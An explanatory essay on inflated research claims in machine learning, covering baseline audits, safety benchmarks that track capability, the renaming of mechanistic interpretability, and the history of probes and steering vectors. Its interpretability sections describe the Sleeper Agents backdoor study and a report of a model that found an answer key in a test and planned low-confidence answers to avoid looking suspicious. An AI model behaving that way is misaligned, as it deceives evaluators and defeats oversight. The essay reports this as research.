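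In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined recommender systems, which predict what a customer will want to buy or watch. They tried to reproduce the results of 18 papers that proposed deep-learning methods at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and succeeded with seven. They then tuned several simple methods, trying 35 combinations of settings for each. Most of these simple methods recommend items that similar users liked, or items similar to the user's earlier choices. Six of the seven new methods often lost to the simple ones. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item among the top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the new method.

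The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20 percent. It beat a tuned linear model from 2011 by at most 5 percent, and on some measures not at all. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

The smaller audit had its own bias, because it retuned the old methods but ran the new ones with their inventors' published settings. The auditors considered this appropriate because they used the inventors' data and code, but retuning the new methods too might have reduced their deficit.

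Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with 13 losses published between 2006 and 2019, and with one of these combined with a technique for selecting training examples. They tuned each method equally, trying 50 combinations of settings, and averaged ten final runs. Papers had often claimed to improve on the contrastive loss by more than 100 percent. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss did best, placing 68.1 percent of images closest to another image of the same species. On photographs of cars and of products, the best newer losses beat it by about three to four percentage points.

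Many of the papers had copied low scores for the older losses from one another, and some of these scores seem to come from the flawed 2016 implementation. Researchers had also presented gains from a better network as gains from their method. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than its competitors did. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7 percent on the bird dataset, compared with 41.1 percent for the competitors' network.

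Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers and could not tell which methods were better. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network design, and the most common combination appeared in just 22 of them. The missing comparisons do not show that the old methods would have won. The results did suggest that switching to a better network design usually helps more than pruning does.

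Audits sometimes confirm part of a claimed gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten newer optimizers with the standard one, AdamW. Optimizers are the rules that decide how to adjust a network's weights during training. The newer optimizers' inventors had claimed that they trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Tuning a single setting of AdamW in a widely copied recipe doubled its speed. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best newer optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights.

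Even careful audits can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked AdEMAMix first, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar methods did best. They think the difference comes largely from how much text each study processed per training step. Rankings also changed with training length, and several methods that beat AdamW in short runs lost much of their lead in longer ones. A comparison at one training budget therefore supports a claim only about that budget.

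### Remove the enabling change

Anyone who says that an old method now works should be able to name the change that made the difference. Researchers can test that explanation by removing the change and measuring again. The explanation is probably right if the gain disappears, but a gain that remains has some other cause.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined SpectralCF, a recommender whose original paper credited its success to a new mathematical operation on the network of users and items. On the paper's own split of a film-rating dataset into training and test data, SpectralCF beat the best simple alternative by a wide margin. But they noticed that the popularity of films in the test data was very different from what a random split would produce. When they split the data at random, as the paper had described, SpectralCF did worse than recommending the most popular films to everyone,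 which showed that its apparent advantage had come from the original split.

The enabling change must also be part of the new method, which was not true of AlexNet's graphics processors. Researchers can check this by making the same change to the old method. For instance, Musgrave and colleagues found a 2019 paper whose code kept certain network weights fixed during training. According to a comment in the code, this added two percentage points on the bird photographs. The paper did not mention this step, which could also have been used with any of the older losses.

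Removing one component at a time can miss a cause that has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, so an experimenter might conclude that neither matters. The same mistake would arise with a revived method that has two new ingredients, each sufficient for the gain. Removing both together would show that the gain depends on them.

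The opposite error occurs when the method's other settings were chosen with the new ingredient in place. Removing the ingredient then causes a large drop in performance that retuning would partly reverse.

### Look for outside users and a known answer

Inventors know which settings and tasks suit their method, so other people's results with it are better evidence than their own. Ideally, those people test it on a problem whose answer someone else already knows, such as finding a fault that a colleague planted in a network. The method has improved if they find the answer more often with it than with the old version.

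Leavitt and Morcos recount an example by the researcher Ferenc Huszár of how knowing the right answer can reveal a method's failure. In the example, an internal unit responds most strongly to random static. A common technique explains a unit by generating the image that should activate it most, but for this unit it may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like static. Someone who didn't know what the unit responded to might accept the gray square as an explanation.

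When other researchers use a method on problems with no known answer, this may show only that the method is popular. Researchers applied saliency methods widely, including to medical images, while critics were still finding basic faults in them. Easy tests are also weak evidence. Three of the six most common test setups in the pruning literature used a set of handwritten digits that simple models can classify with over 99 percent accuracy, which leaves hardly any room for a better method to score higher.

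Lack of outside use is weak evidence against a method, because people may not have tried it. Blalock and colleagues counted dozens of modern pruning methods that no later paper had compared with its own method.

### Safety scores that track general capability

An AI safety method's score can also depend on how capable the underlying model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety instead measure general capability. If they do, a company can train a larger model and report the higher score as progress on safety.

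They first gave each model a capability score. They took its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and combined them with the weights that best spread the models apart. This combination, the first principal component, captured about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

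The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates answers by how much people would like them. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues counted around half of the safety benchmarks as tracking capability. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games, the correlation was −0.50, so more capable models tended to behave worse.

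Ren and colleagues suggest that some areas of safety research may be studying capability under another name. A measure's formula can reveal this overlap. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's stated confidence is justified, is the sum of two terms. One is the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and the other shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the mismatch alone.

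A high correlation with capability across models does not discredit an experiment on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work well for comparing methods on the same model, because the model's accuracy usually changes little. But they doubt that researchers will keep to same-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, and cite work on image classifiers where later papers drifted away from scores that controlled for capability. They also call many methods for supervising very capable AI systems repackaged capability research, because two datasets common in that work had capability correlations of 0.78 and 0.89. That claim goes further than the evidence, since correlations for the datasets do not show what the methods add on a fixed model.

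The correlations also describe the models of 2024 and may not hold for others. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness benchmarks measured something separate from capability in earlier models but came to track capability in later ones, so old figures need rechecking.

### Whether the tests punish young methods

Someone working on a new method could object that these tests favor the older one, because people have had years to tune it and find suitable tasks for it, while the new one is still clumsy. Neural networks are the best evidence for this objection. In the late 1990s, a fair comparison would often have shown support vector machines performing as well as neural networks or better, and anyone who took that result as a forecast would have failed to predict the success of deep learning.

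One test is to compare the new method with the old one after tuning each separately and with similar effort. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, warns against tuning a new method extensively while leaving AdamW at its default settings, and also against forcing AdamW's settings on the new method. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the newer optimizer Lion, so using the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. It also helps to compare the methods at several model sizes. There is good reason to be patient with a new method that loses today if its results improve relative to the old one's as scale increases. The newer optimizers' advantage instead shrank as models grew.

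The tests also apply only to claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition as a starting point. A team that says it is trying out an idea doesn't need a tuned baseline until it claims that the idea works better than earlier methods.

The objection still holds for the last test, because outside users take years to appear and reviewers may treat their absence as a failure. For a method that is a few months old, it is fairer to call the result unknown. Its developers can still compare the formulas and run the random-model control in their first paper. For methods that explain an already trained network, the control requires no retraining, and some versions need no more computation than a single run of the network.

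## Language-model interpretability renamed mechanistic interpretability

Research on the inner workings of language models took a new name in the early 2020s. Computational linguists had been doing this research since about 2016 and usually called it interpretability or analysis. By 2024 many of them were calling it mechanistic interpretability, a name that came from researchers who studied image models. Because a whole field was renamed, there is no single pair of old and new methods to compare on the same model.

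### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found researchers using the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. In its narrow technical sense, it means explaining a network by the causal mechanisms inside it. A standard example involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information forward from earlier text. Given the letters ABABA, a model can predict B using two kinds of head together. One marks each letter with the letter before it. The other, called an induction head, finds the letter marked "after A", which is B, and makes B more likely to come next. Researchers can test this explanation by switching the heads off and checking whether the prediction gets worse.

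Some researchers want a still narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. The explanation of induction heads would not qualify, because it leaves out how the model recognizes that the text is repeating. Most early work in the field would not qualify either.

In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's activations or weights is mechanistic, including ordinary probing. The other two senses are cultural. The narrow cultural sense covers any work by the community that formed around Chris Olah's research on circuits, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, at least on language models.

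The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" includes a claim about causes. A reader who has that sense in mind may credit a study with causal evidence when the researchers meant only that they had looked inside the model. This is an example of the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

### From images to language

When Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on circuits from saliency methods, machine learning research focused mostly on computer vision. At one of the field's main conferences that year, papers citing the leading vision conference outnumbered those citing any computational linguistics conference by more than three to one.

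Language researchers mostly used probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons, and only occasionally borrowed saliency methods. Some checked their findings by intervening in the network. They had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and in 2020 the main conference on computational linguistics added an interpretability track.

In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned from image models to language models. It defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, and the group's work on induction heads went further by explaining how two heads work together. But Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of what language researchers were already doing.

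The two groups rarely read each other's work. Until about mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only meetings, and some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and when its papers reached academic conferences, they complained publicly that it was reinventing their tools.

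It also became unclear which work counted as mechanistic. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, although ROME relies on activation patching. The community later accepted even gradient-based attribution as mechanistic, though the name had originally excluded it.

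According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers already working on language-model interpretability adopted the name anyway, partly because charities concerned about AI risk had given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability and students wanted to work on it. Saphra had published in the older field before the split, so she and Wiegreffe are not neutral observers, but anyone can check their claims about who published first.

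### Activation patching and its missing two years

Activation patching is the clearest case of lost credit. It tests whether a particular part of a network affects an output:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect.
3. Partway through the second run, replace one activation with the value saved from the first.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its output with what it gives for the second prompt without the replacement.

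If the output moves toward the first prompt's output, the replaced activation carries some of the difference between the two prompts. A probe can't establish this, because it only shows that information is present.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used the procedure to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured how likely the model was to continue a sentence with "he" rather than "she". After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio:

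*13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6*

To measure how much of this passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it has when the word is "man". The neuron's indirect effect is the resulting proportional change in the ratio. In a hypothetical case where the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5, a tiny part of the total. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its original value.

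Much of the bias passed through relatively few components, and the bias was stronger in larger models. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which is surprising because the network's parts interact in complicated ways.

Vig and colleagues took the method from medical statistics and credited its inventors. Medical researchers might use it to separate a drug's direct effect from the effect of the aspirin that patients take for headaches the drug causes. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but they can run a network on the same sentence as often as necessary.

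Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used interventions to find out whether a network had learned a specific algorithm. Dancing implies moving, but "not" reverses the implication, so not moving implies not dancing. A simple program can handle such cases by storing the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

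The language model BERT, trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs, got 94.4 percent of the pairs without "not" right but only 2.2 percent of those with it. After further training on pairs with "not", it scored 90 percent on word pairs that it had not seen negated. Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the model worked like a program that stores the relation between the words. They replaced internal states with states from pairs with the opposite relation. If a state stores the relation, replacing it should reverse the answer, as changing the stored relation would in the program. The model matched the program on large subsets of the examples, but not all.

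Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the 2022 paper that introduced ROME, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and Geiger had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Meng's version, a useful variation on the same four steps, added random noise to the name of a person or thing and then restored saved activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. The ROME paper cited Vig's work, but others left out that credit when they later summarized the paper.

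By the definitions used here, activation patching was neither revived nor repackaged, because nobody had given up on it between 2020 and 2022 and Meng and colleagues acknowledged where it came from. But a newcomer who began with their 2022 paper could easily miss Geiger's way of testing a whole algorithm, and might well reinvent it.

### Three charges of reinvention

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, accused the AI safety community of reinventing, reframing or renaming several existing lines of research. He had often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading widely. In a survey of interpretability he co-wrote, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four consisted largely of the safety community's work. He criticized whole research programs as well as single names, such as "contrast-consistent search" for what he considered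 a kind of probe.

Casper's best-known criticism was that *polysemanticity* and *superposition* were new words for what Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had called *entanglement* by 2012. In an entangled network, each unit mixes several properties of the input. Suppose one unit holds an object's size plus its brightness, and another holds its size minus its brightness. Neither unit has a clear meaning, but half their sum gives the size and half their difference gives the brightness. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. This is close to the older idea, so Casper is largely right about polysemanticity.

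Superposition is a more specific idea, that a network stores more features than it has units. Three features can share two units if each has its own direction, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the results gives a reading for that feature. Here the readings are 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative values with zero leaves only the first. If the first two features occur together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each of those two features reads as only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

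In the example of size and brightness, remixing the units gives each property its own unit. No remixing can do that for three features in two units, so entanglement and superposition are different. But Casper also cited closer precedents for superposition. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the term in 2016 to describe how a word's vector combines its several meanings, and in 1989 Simon Thorpe studied how a set of units can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers added experiments on small networks that showed when superposition appears. Casper acknowledged that they also discussed earlier work much more fully than Olah's papers of 2017 and 2020 had.

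Some researchers replied that reframing an idea can be valuable, and that it is normal for two groups to study the same topic using different terms. One argued that Casper needed to point to a result that someone had claimed as new but that already existed, because people who publish on the same topic are seldom doing the same technical work. Casper answered that having two sets of terms had confused and limited him personally. He also thought that the older literature had produced useful ways to train disentangled networks, while the safety community had not. He was more concerned about the duplicated effort than the missing citations.

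It is reasonable to ask for a specific duplicated result, and activation patching is a better example than superposition. Casper's point about training methods also has some merit. In 2022, Anthropic published a network design in which neurons in the same layer compete, to make each neuron's meaning clearer. According to Casper, competition between neurons was a familiar remedy for entanglement, and AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012.

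He also compared explaining circuits to *program synthesis*, in which a computer writes a program from a description or from examples. Given the input-output pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), it might write a program that doubles its input. Someone who studies a circuit must likewise think of a program that the network could be running and then test it. Casper thought testing was the easier part. Program synthesis does not yet work well on large problems, so he expected circuit explanations to stay limited to simple behaviors until researchers automated the search for candidate programs.

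One critic said that "reinvention" was far too strong a word for this, and that work on toy problems has often led to theories that solve real ones. Casper replied that toy problems are easy because a person can write the program by hand, and that six years of circuit research had shown no clear trend toward competitive tools. Another critic pointed out that circuit researchers already compared their work to reverse engineering compiled software. Casper answered that these researchers had drawn the analogy but had not taken any methods from it.

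Program synthesis and circuit research share a difficulty more than a method. Many programs can turn 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 4 and 6. Any of them may do for program synthesis, but a circuit researcher wants the one the network actually uses, and can intervene on its weights and activations to check. The similarity therefore doesn't establish that anyone renamed an old technique, though it is a good reason to read the older literature.

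Casper warned more specifically about testing that finding a circuit by removing everything a task does not need compresses the network, and the small network left over may not reflect how the full one works. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found that a network with random weights can perform a task once the right weights are removed. A subnetwork that performs well on its own is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism, for the same reason that a probe's success is weak evidence when it also succeeds on a random network.

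The remaining charge was that detecting deception in an AI system is almost the same technical problem as detecting a *trojan*. A trojan is a hidden behavior, triggered by a particular cue, that someone plants in a network, usually by tampering with its training data. For example, a classifier might read stop signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker. A deceptive system might similarly behave well until it finds a chance to misbehave. Casper thought the main difference was that deception arises by accident in training, while trojans are usually planted on purpose.

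In reply, one researcher called it a big stretch to equate trojans with deception. A trojan makes a network behave very differently when its cue appears, but deception doesn't have to involve such a change, and whether an answer counts as deceptive depends partly on the reasoning behind it. Researchers have nonetheless used trojans as a stand-in for deception. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Researchers know the cue in such an experiment because they chose it. A model that learned to deceive on its own may not have a single cue to find, so methods for detecting trojans may carry over only in part.

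### The slump of 2024 and 2025

The field went through its own cycle within a few years of getting its name, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recounts on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that researchers made their first big breakthrough in 2023, when they found that models represent concepts by combinations of neurons. They used sparse autoencoders to sort out the combinations in a small model with 512 neurons, and one of the resulting features seemed to stand for God. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

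His history shows how quickly researchers can forget earlier work. Long before 2023, Thorpe and Arora had described the idea that units represent concepts in combination. The new contribution that year was a tool that seemed to separate the combinations in a language model.

According to Alexander, by 2024 and 2025 the tools that had worked on very simple models were failing on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. The "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to religion. Researchers who tried to use the features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally did no better than with simpler methods.

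In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce one to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to start from high-level patterns in a model's activations. A 2023 study by Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind fits their argument. It examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The researchers identified the attention heads responsible, but their explanation of what those heads did held only partly when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

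Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, changed his approach that December. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues wrote that progress toward fully reverse engineering networks had disappointed them. They planned instead to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

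Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared it to debugging, where knowing the cause of a fault lets someone fix it more reliably than seeing only the symptoms. As evidence of progress, he pointed to his team's small language models, whose circuits were much simpler to trace because almost all the weights were zero. Casper had complained in 2023 that safety researchers put too little work into building models like these, which are designed to be easier to understand.

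The disagreement is about whether partial understanding is useful soon enough. A simple detector that works on today's models helps now but may fail on the next generation without anyone knowing why. A full explanation would be more dependable, but no one has produced one for a large model. Gao's results are on models far smaller than those people use, so they show that the goal is reachable in principle but give little evidence about the resources it would require at full scale.

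The slump affected researchers' confidence more than their numbers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the field's NeurIPS workshop in December 2025. Haigh made a similar point about AI in the 1970s.

### What came back in 2026

Alexander says that mechanistic interpretability is starting to feel exciting again, but that researchers have given up hope of a single correct technique. He lists linear probes first among current tools, calling them both the "dumbest possible technique" and a workhorse of the field. He also lists sparse autoencoders and several newer methods.

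The *activation verbalizer* is one of the newer methods. Researchers give a second language model the activations of the model they are studying, and train it by rewarding correct statements about what that model was reading or how it will answer. This interpreter can then describe new activations in plain English. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, came across an answer key during a test, the interpreter's description of its activations included a plan to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". The model then answered as the description said it would.

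The match with the model's behavior makes that description more credible, but Alexander lists several weaknesses of the method. An interpreter may miss misbehavior unlike anything in its training, and it tends to output a guess when it lacks the answer. If it is a copy of the model under study, it may share that model's faults. It is also a black box that can't explain how it produced its description.

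An activation verbalizer is therefore mechanistic only in the broad sense, because it reads a model's internals without identifying any mechanism. It also depends on a language model that can put activations into words, so part of the field's recovery probably comes from better models. Reverse engineering, the field's original aim, has not recovered as much. Alexander concludes that current tools can "help around the edges" but that nobody should rely on them as a solution.

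The term "mechanistic interpretability" stayed in use while the work it described changed, whereas usually an old method returns under a new name. People now often say "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability when they mean reverse engineering, so it helps to check which meaning an older text uses. When people promised in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would detect deception, they often meant that reverse engineering would, and a good probe in 2026 does not fulfill that promise.

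### What the workshops now count

The field's workshops welcomed a wide range of work from the start. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced the first academic workshop and invited anything that led to a principled understanding of model internals, "even if it's not 'traditional' mech interp". The call for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for work that uses a network's internal states to understand it. For the 2026 workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno defined the subject as "the study of how neural networks function" and planned the program around the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

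The New England workshop, NEMI (2026), listed probes and feature attribution among its topics and accepted work on "all aspects of interpretability". Saphra was on its senior program committee. Activation patching was on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one, which gave only examples. The workshop drew over 100 submissions and nearly 300 people, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026).

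Other groups still use a narrower meaning. The call for BlackboxNLP (2026), the older community's workshop, lists mechanistic interpretability as one of many topics and explains it as reverse engineering. Decoding information from a model's representations and steering its output are separate topics. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review whose many authors include Casper, Nanda and Geiger, covers both reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability but distinguishes between them. Reverse engineering starts with a component and looks for its role, whereas concept-based interpretability, which includes probing, starts with a role and looks for the component that fills it. Researchers who still pursue the ambitious version also distinguish it from standard methods for probing and steering models. According to *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*,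 those methods don't meet the ambitious version's standard of faithfulness.

The two communities agree more on how to check results than on what to call them. For 2026, BlackboxNLP added a special track for papers that reproduce well-known findings and encouraged authors to use random baselines. *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), a workshop at the mathematics institute IPAM, likewise warned that an untrained model can yield visually compelling but uninformative explanations. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) to authors asked for rigorous replications and critiques, and said the organizers would reject papers that played down significant limitations.

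## Probes and concept directions, returned as representation engineering and safety monitors

Alexander counts linear probes among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability in 2026, but five years earlier they had a poor reputation. Experiments between 2018 and 2021 had convinced many computational linguists that a probe can succeed without revealing much about the network. Researchers have since revived probes, along with a simpler method that finds a direction from two averages, under names such as contrast-consistent search, representation engineering and persona vectors. Google and Anthropic also use probes to monitor their models for misuse.

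### One vector for reading and steering

Imagine a layer with only two units. Two sentences about music produce the activations (7, 3) and (9, 5), and two sentences about other subjects produce (3, 3) and (5, 5). The averages of the two groups are (8, 4) and (4, 4). Subtracting the second from the first gives the *difference-of-means direction*:

*v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (8, 4) − (4, 4) = (4, 0)*

A linear classifier can detect the concept in new activations *h* by using the numbers in *v* as its weights. Its score is the dot product, *v · h*. The music sentences score 28 and 36, and the others score 12 and 20. The point halfway between the two averages scores 24, and a threshold of 24 sorts all four sentences correctly.

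The same vector can change the model's output. Someone who adds it to the activations partway through a run replaces *h* with

*h′ = h + αv*

where *α* sets the strength. With *α* = 1, (3, 3) becomes (7, 3) and (5, 5) becomes (9, 5), which are exactly the activations of the music sentences. The later layers now receive numbers that normally come from a sentence about music, so the model should become more likely to write about music. A vector used in this way is a *steering vector*.

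Training a probe may produce a different direction. In this example, both units also rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to music, and the weights *w* = (1, −1) cancel that variation. Both music sentences then score 4, and both of the others score 0. If a new sentence about gardening produces (7, 7), it scores 28 on *v*, which wrongly counts it as music, but 0 on *w*. However, a good direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering, and here *w* steers worse than *v*. Adding 2*w* to (3, 3) raises its score from 0 to 4 but gives (5, 1), which resembles neither music sentence.

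### Diagnostic classifiers, smile vectors and concept activation vectors

In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov traced the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. Older translation programs had contained explicit grammar, and in 2016 several groups trained classifiers on the activations of the new translation networks to find out how much grammar those networks had learned without it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks that year, and Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues called their version "diagnostic classifiers".

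The difference of means came into image generation from work on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) averaged these lists for faces with an attribute, such as eyeglasses or bangs, and subtracted the average for faces without it. Adding the result to another face's numbers gave that face the attribute.

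*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) used concept vectors for both steering and reading. Its "smile vector" added smiles to photographs or removed them. To detect attributes, White took the dot product of the model's encoding of a face with the vector for each of 40 attributes. With one generator, these classifiers averaged 86 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent for the best purpose-built system in his comparison.

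White also found a flaw that still affects concept directions. In his data, about 53 percent of the women were smiling but only 40 percent of the men, so the smile vector included some of the difference between women and men, and removing a smile also made the face look more masculine. He fixed this by duplicating photographs until smiles were equally common in both groups, which was possible only because the data had labels for sex. His vector for blurriness also changed brightness, apparently because people had labeled darker photographs as blurry. He had no brightness labels, so he blurred a set of images himself and compared them with the originals.

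Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether a concept affects a network's decisions. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, they trained a linear classifier to tell activations for striped pictures from activations for random pictures. Its weights give a direction, *v*, which they called a *concept activation vector*. They then calculated how much the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

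*S = ∇h(a) · v*

Here *a* stands for the activations, *h(a)* for the zebra score that the later layers compute from them, and *∇h* for its gradient. The final measure is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces some vector, so the paper typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and rejected concepts for which this share did not differ reliably from one half.

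Belinkov reports that in 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. By the end of that year, researchers had published ways to read a concept from a model, test its influence and change the model's behavior.

### Why researchers lost confidence in probes

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained networks with one that had random weights. Probes predicted each word's part of speech and, in a harder task, which of more than a thousand grammatical roles it played. The random network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on the first task and within 8 on the second.

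Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorizing word combinations and their labels. Two further experiments supported this. When the probes were trained on only 1 percent of the labeled sentences, those using the untrained network did worse than a rule that gives every word its most common label. Probes could also identify neighboring words more accurately from the untrained network's activations than from those of any trained network. Zhang and Bowman concluded that training does teach networks grammar, but that a probe with plenty of labeled data can make an untrained network look almost as good.

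Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorization directly. Their *control task* gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might have label 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing the labels, since they have nothing to do with grammar. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

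At labeling parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent and a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3. On the control task they scored 71.2 and 92.8. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's two scores, so it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but less selective.

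*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that this control task gives a word the same label every time, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. It proposed a different control, but according to Belinkov, later work found the two almost equivalent. Belinkov also pointed out that random labels for words are hard to extend to properties of whole sentences.

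Another objection is that even a highly selective probe may detect information that the network does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words, and compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

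BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly before Elazar and colleagues removed any information. After they removed detailed part-of-speech information, it predicted only 12 percent correctly, compared with 56 percent after random removal. Probes identified whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing information about where phrases began or ended lowered its accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT depended on it.

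Their removal method was imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two out of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than the original method did. This did not happen with two newer methods, LEACE and mean projection, which removes the difference-of-means direction.

By the time of Belinkov's review, researchers could still use probes to compare how easily different properties can be read from a network, but they needed an intervention to show that the network uses any of them. Language researchers still used probes, though they had largely lost confidence in a probe's accuracy as an explanation of how a network works.

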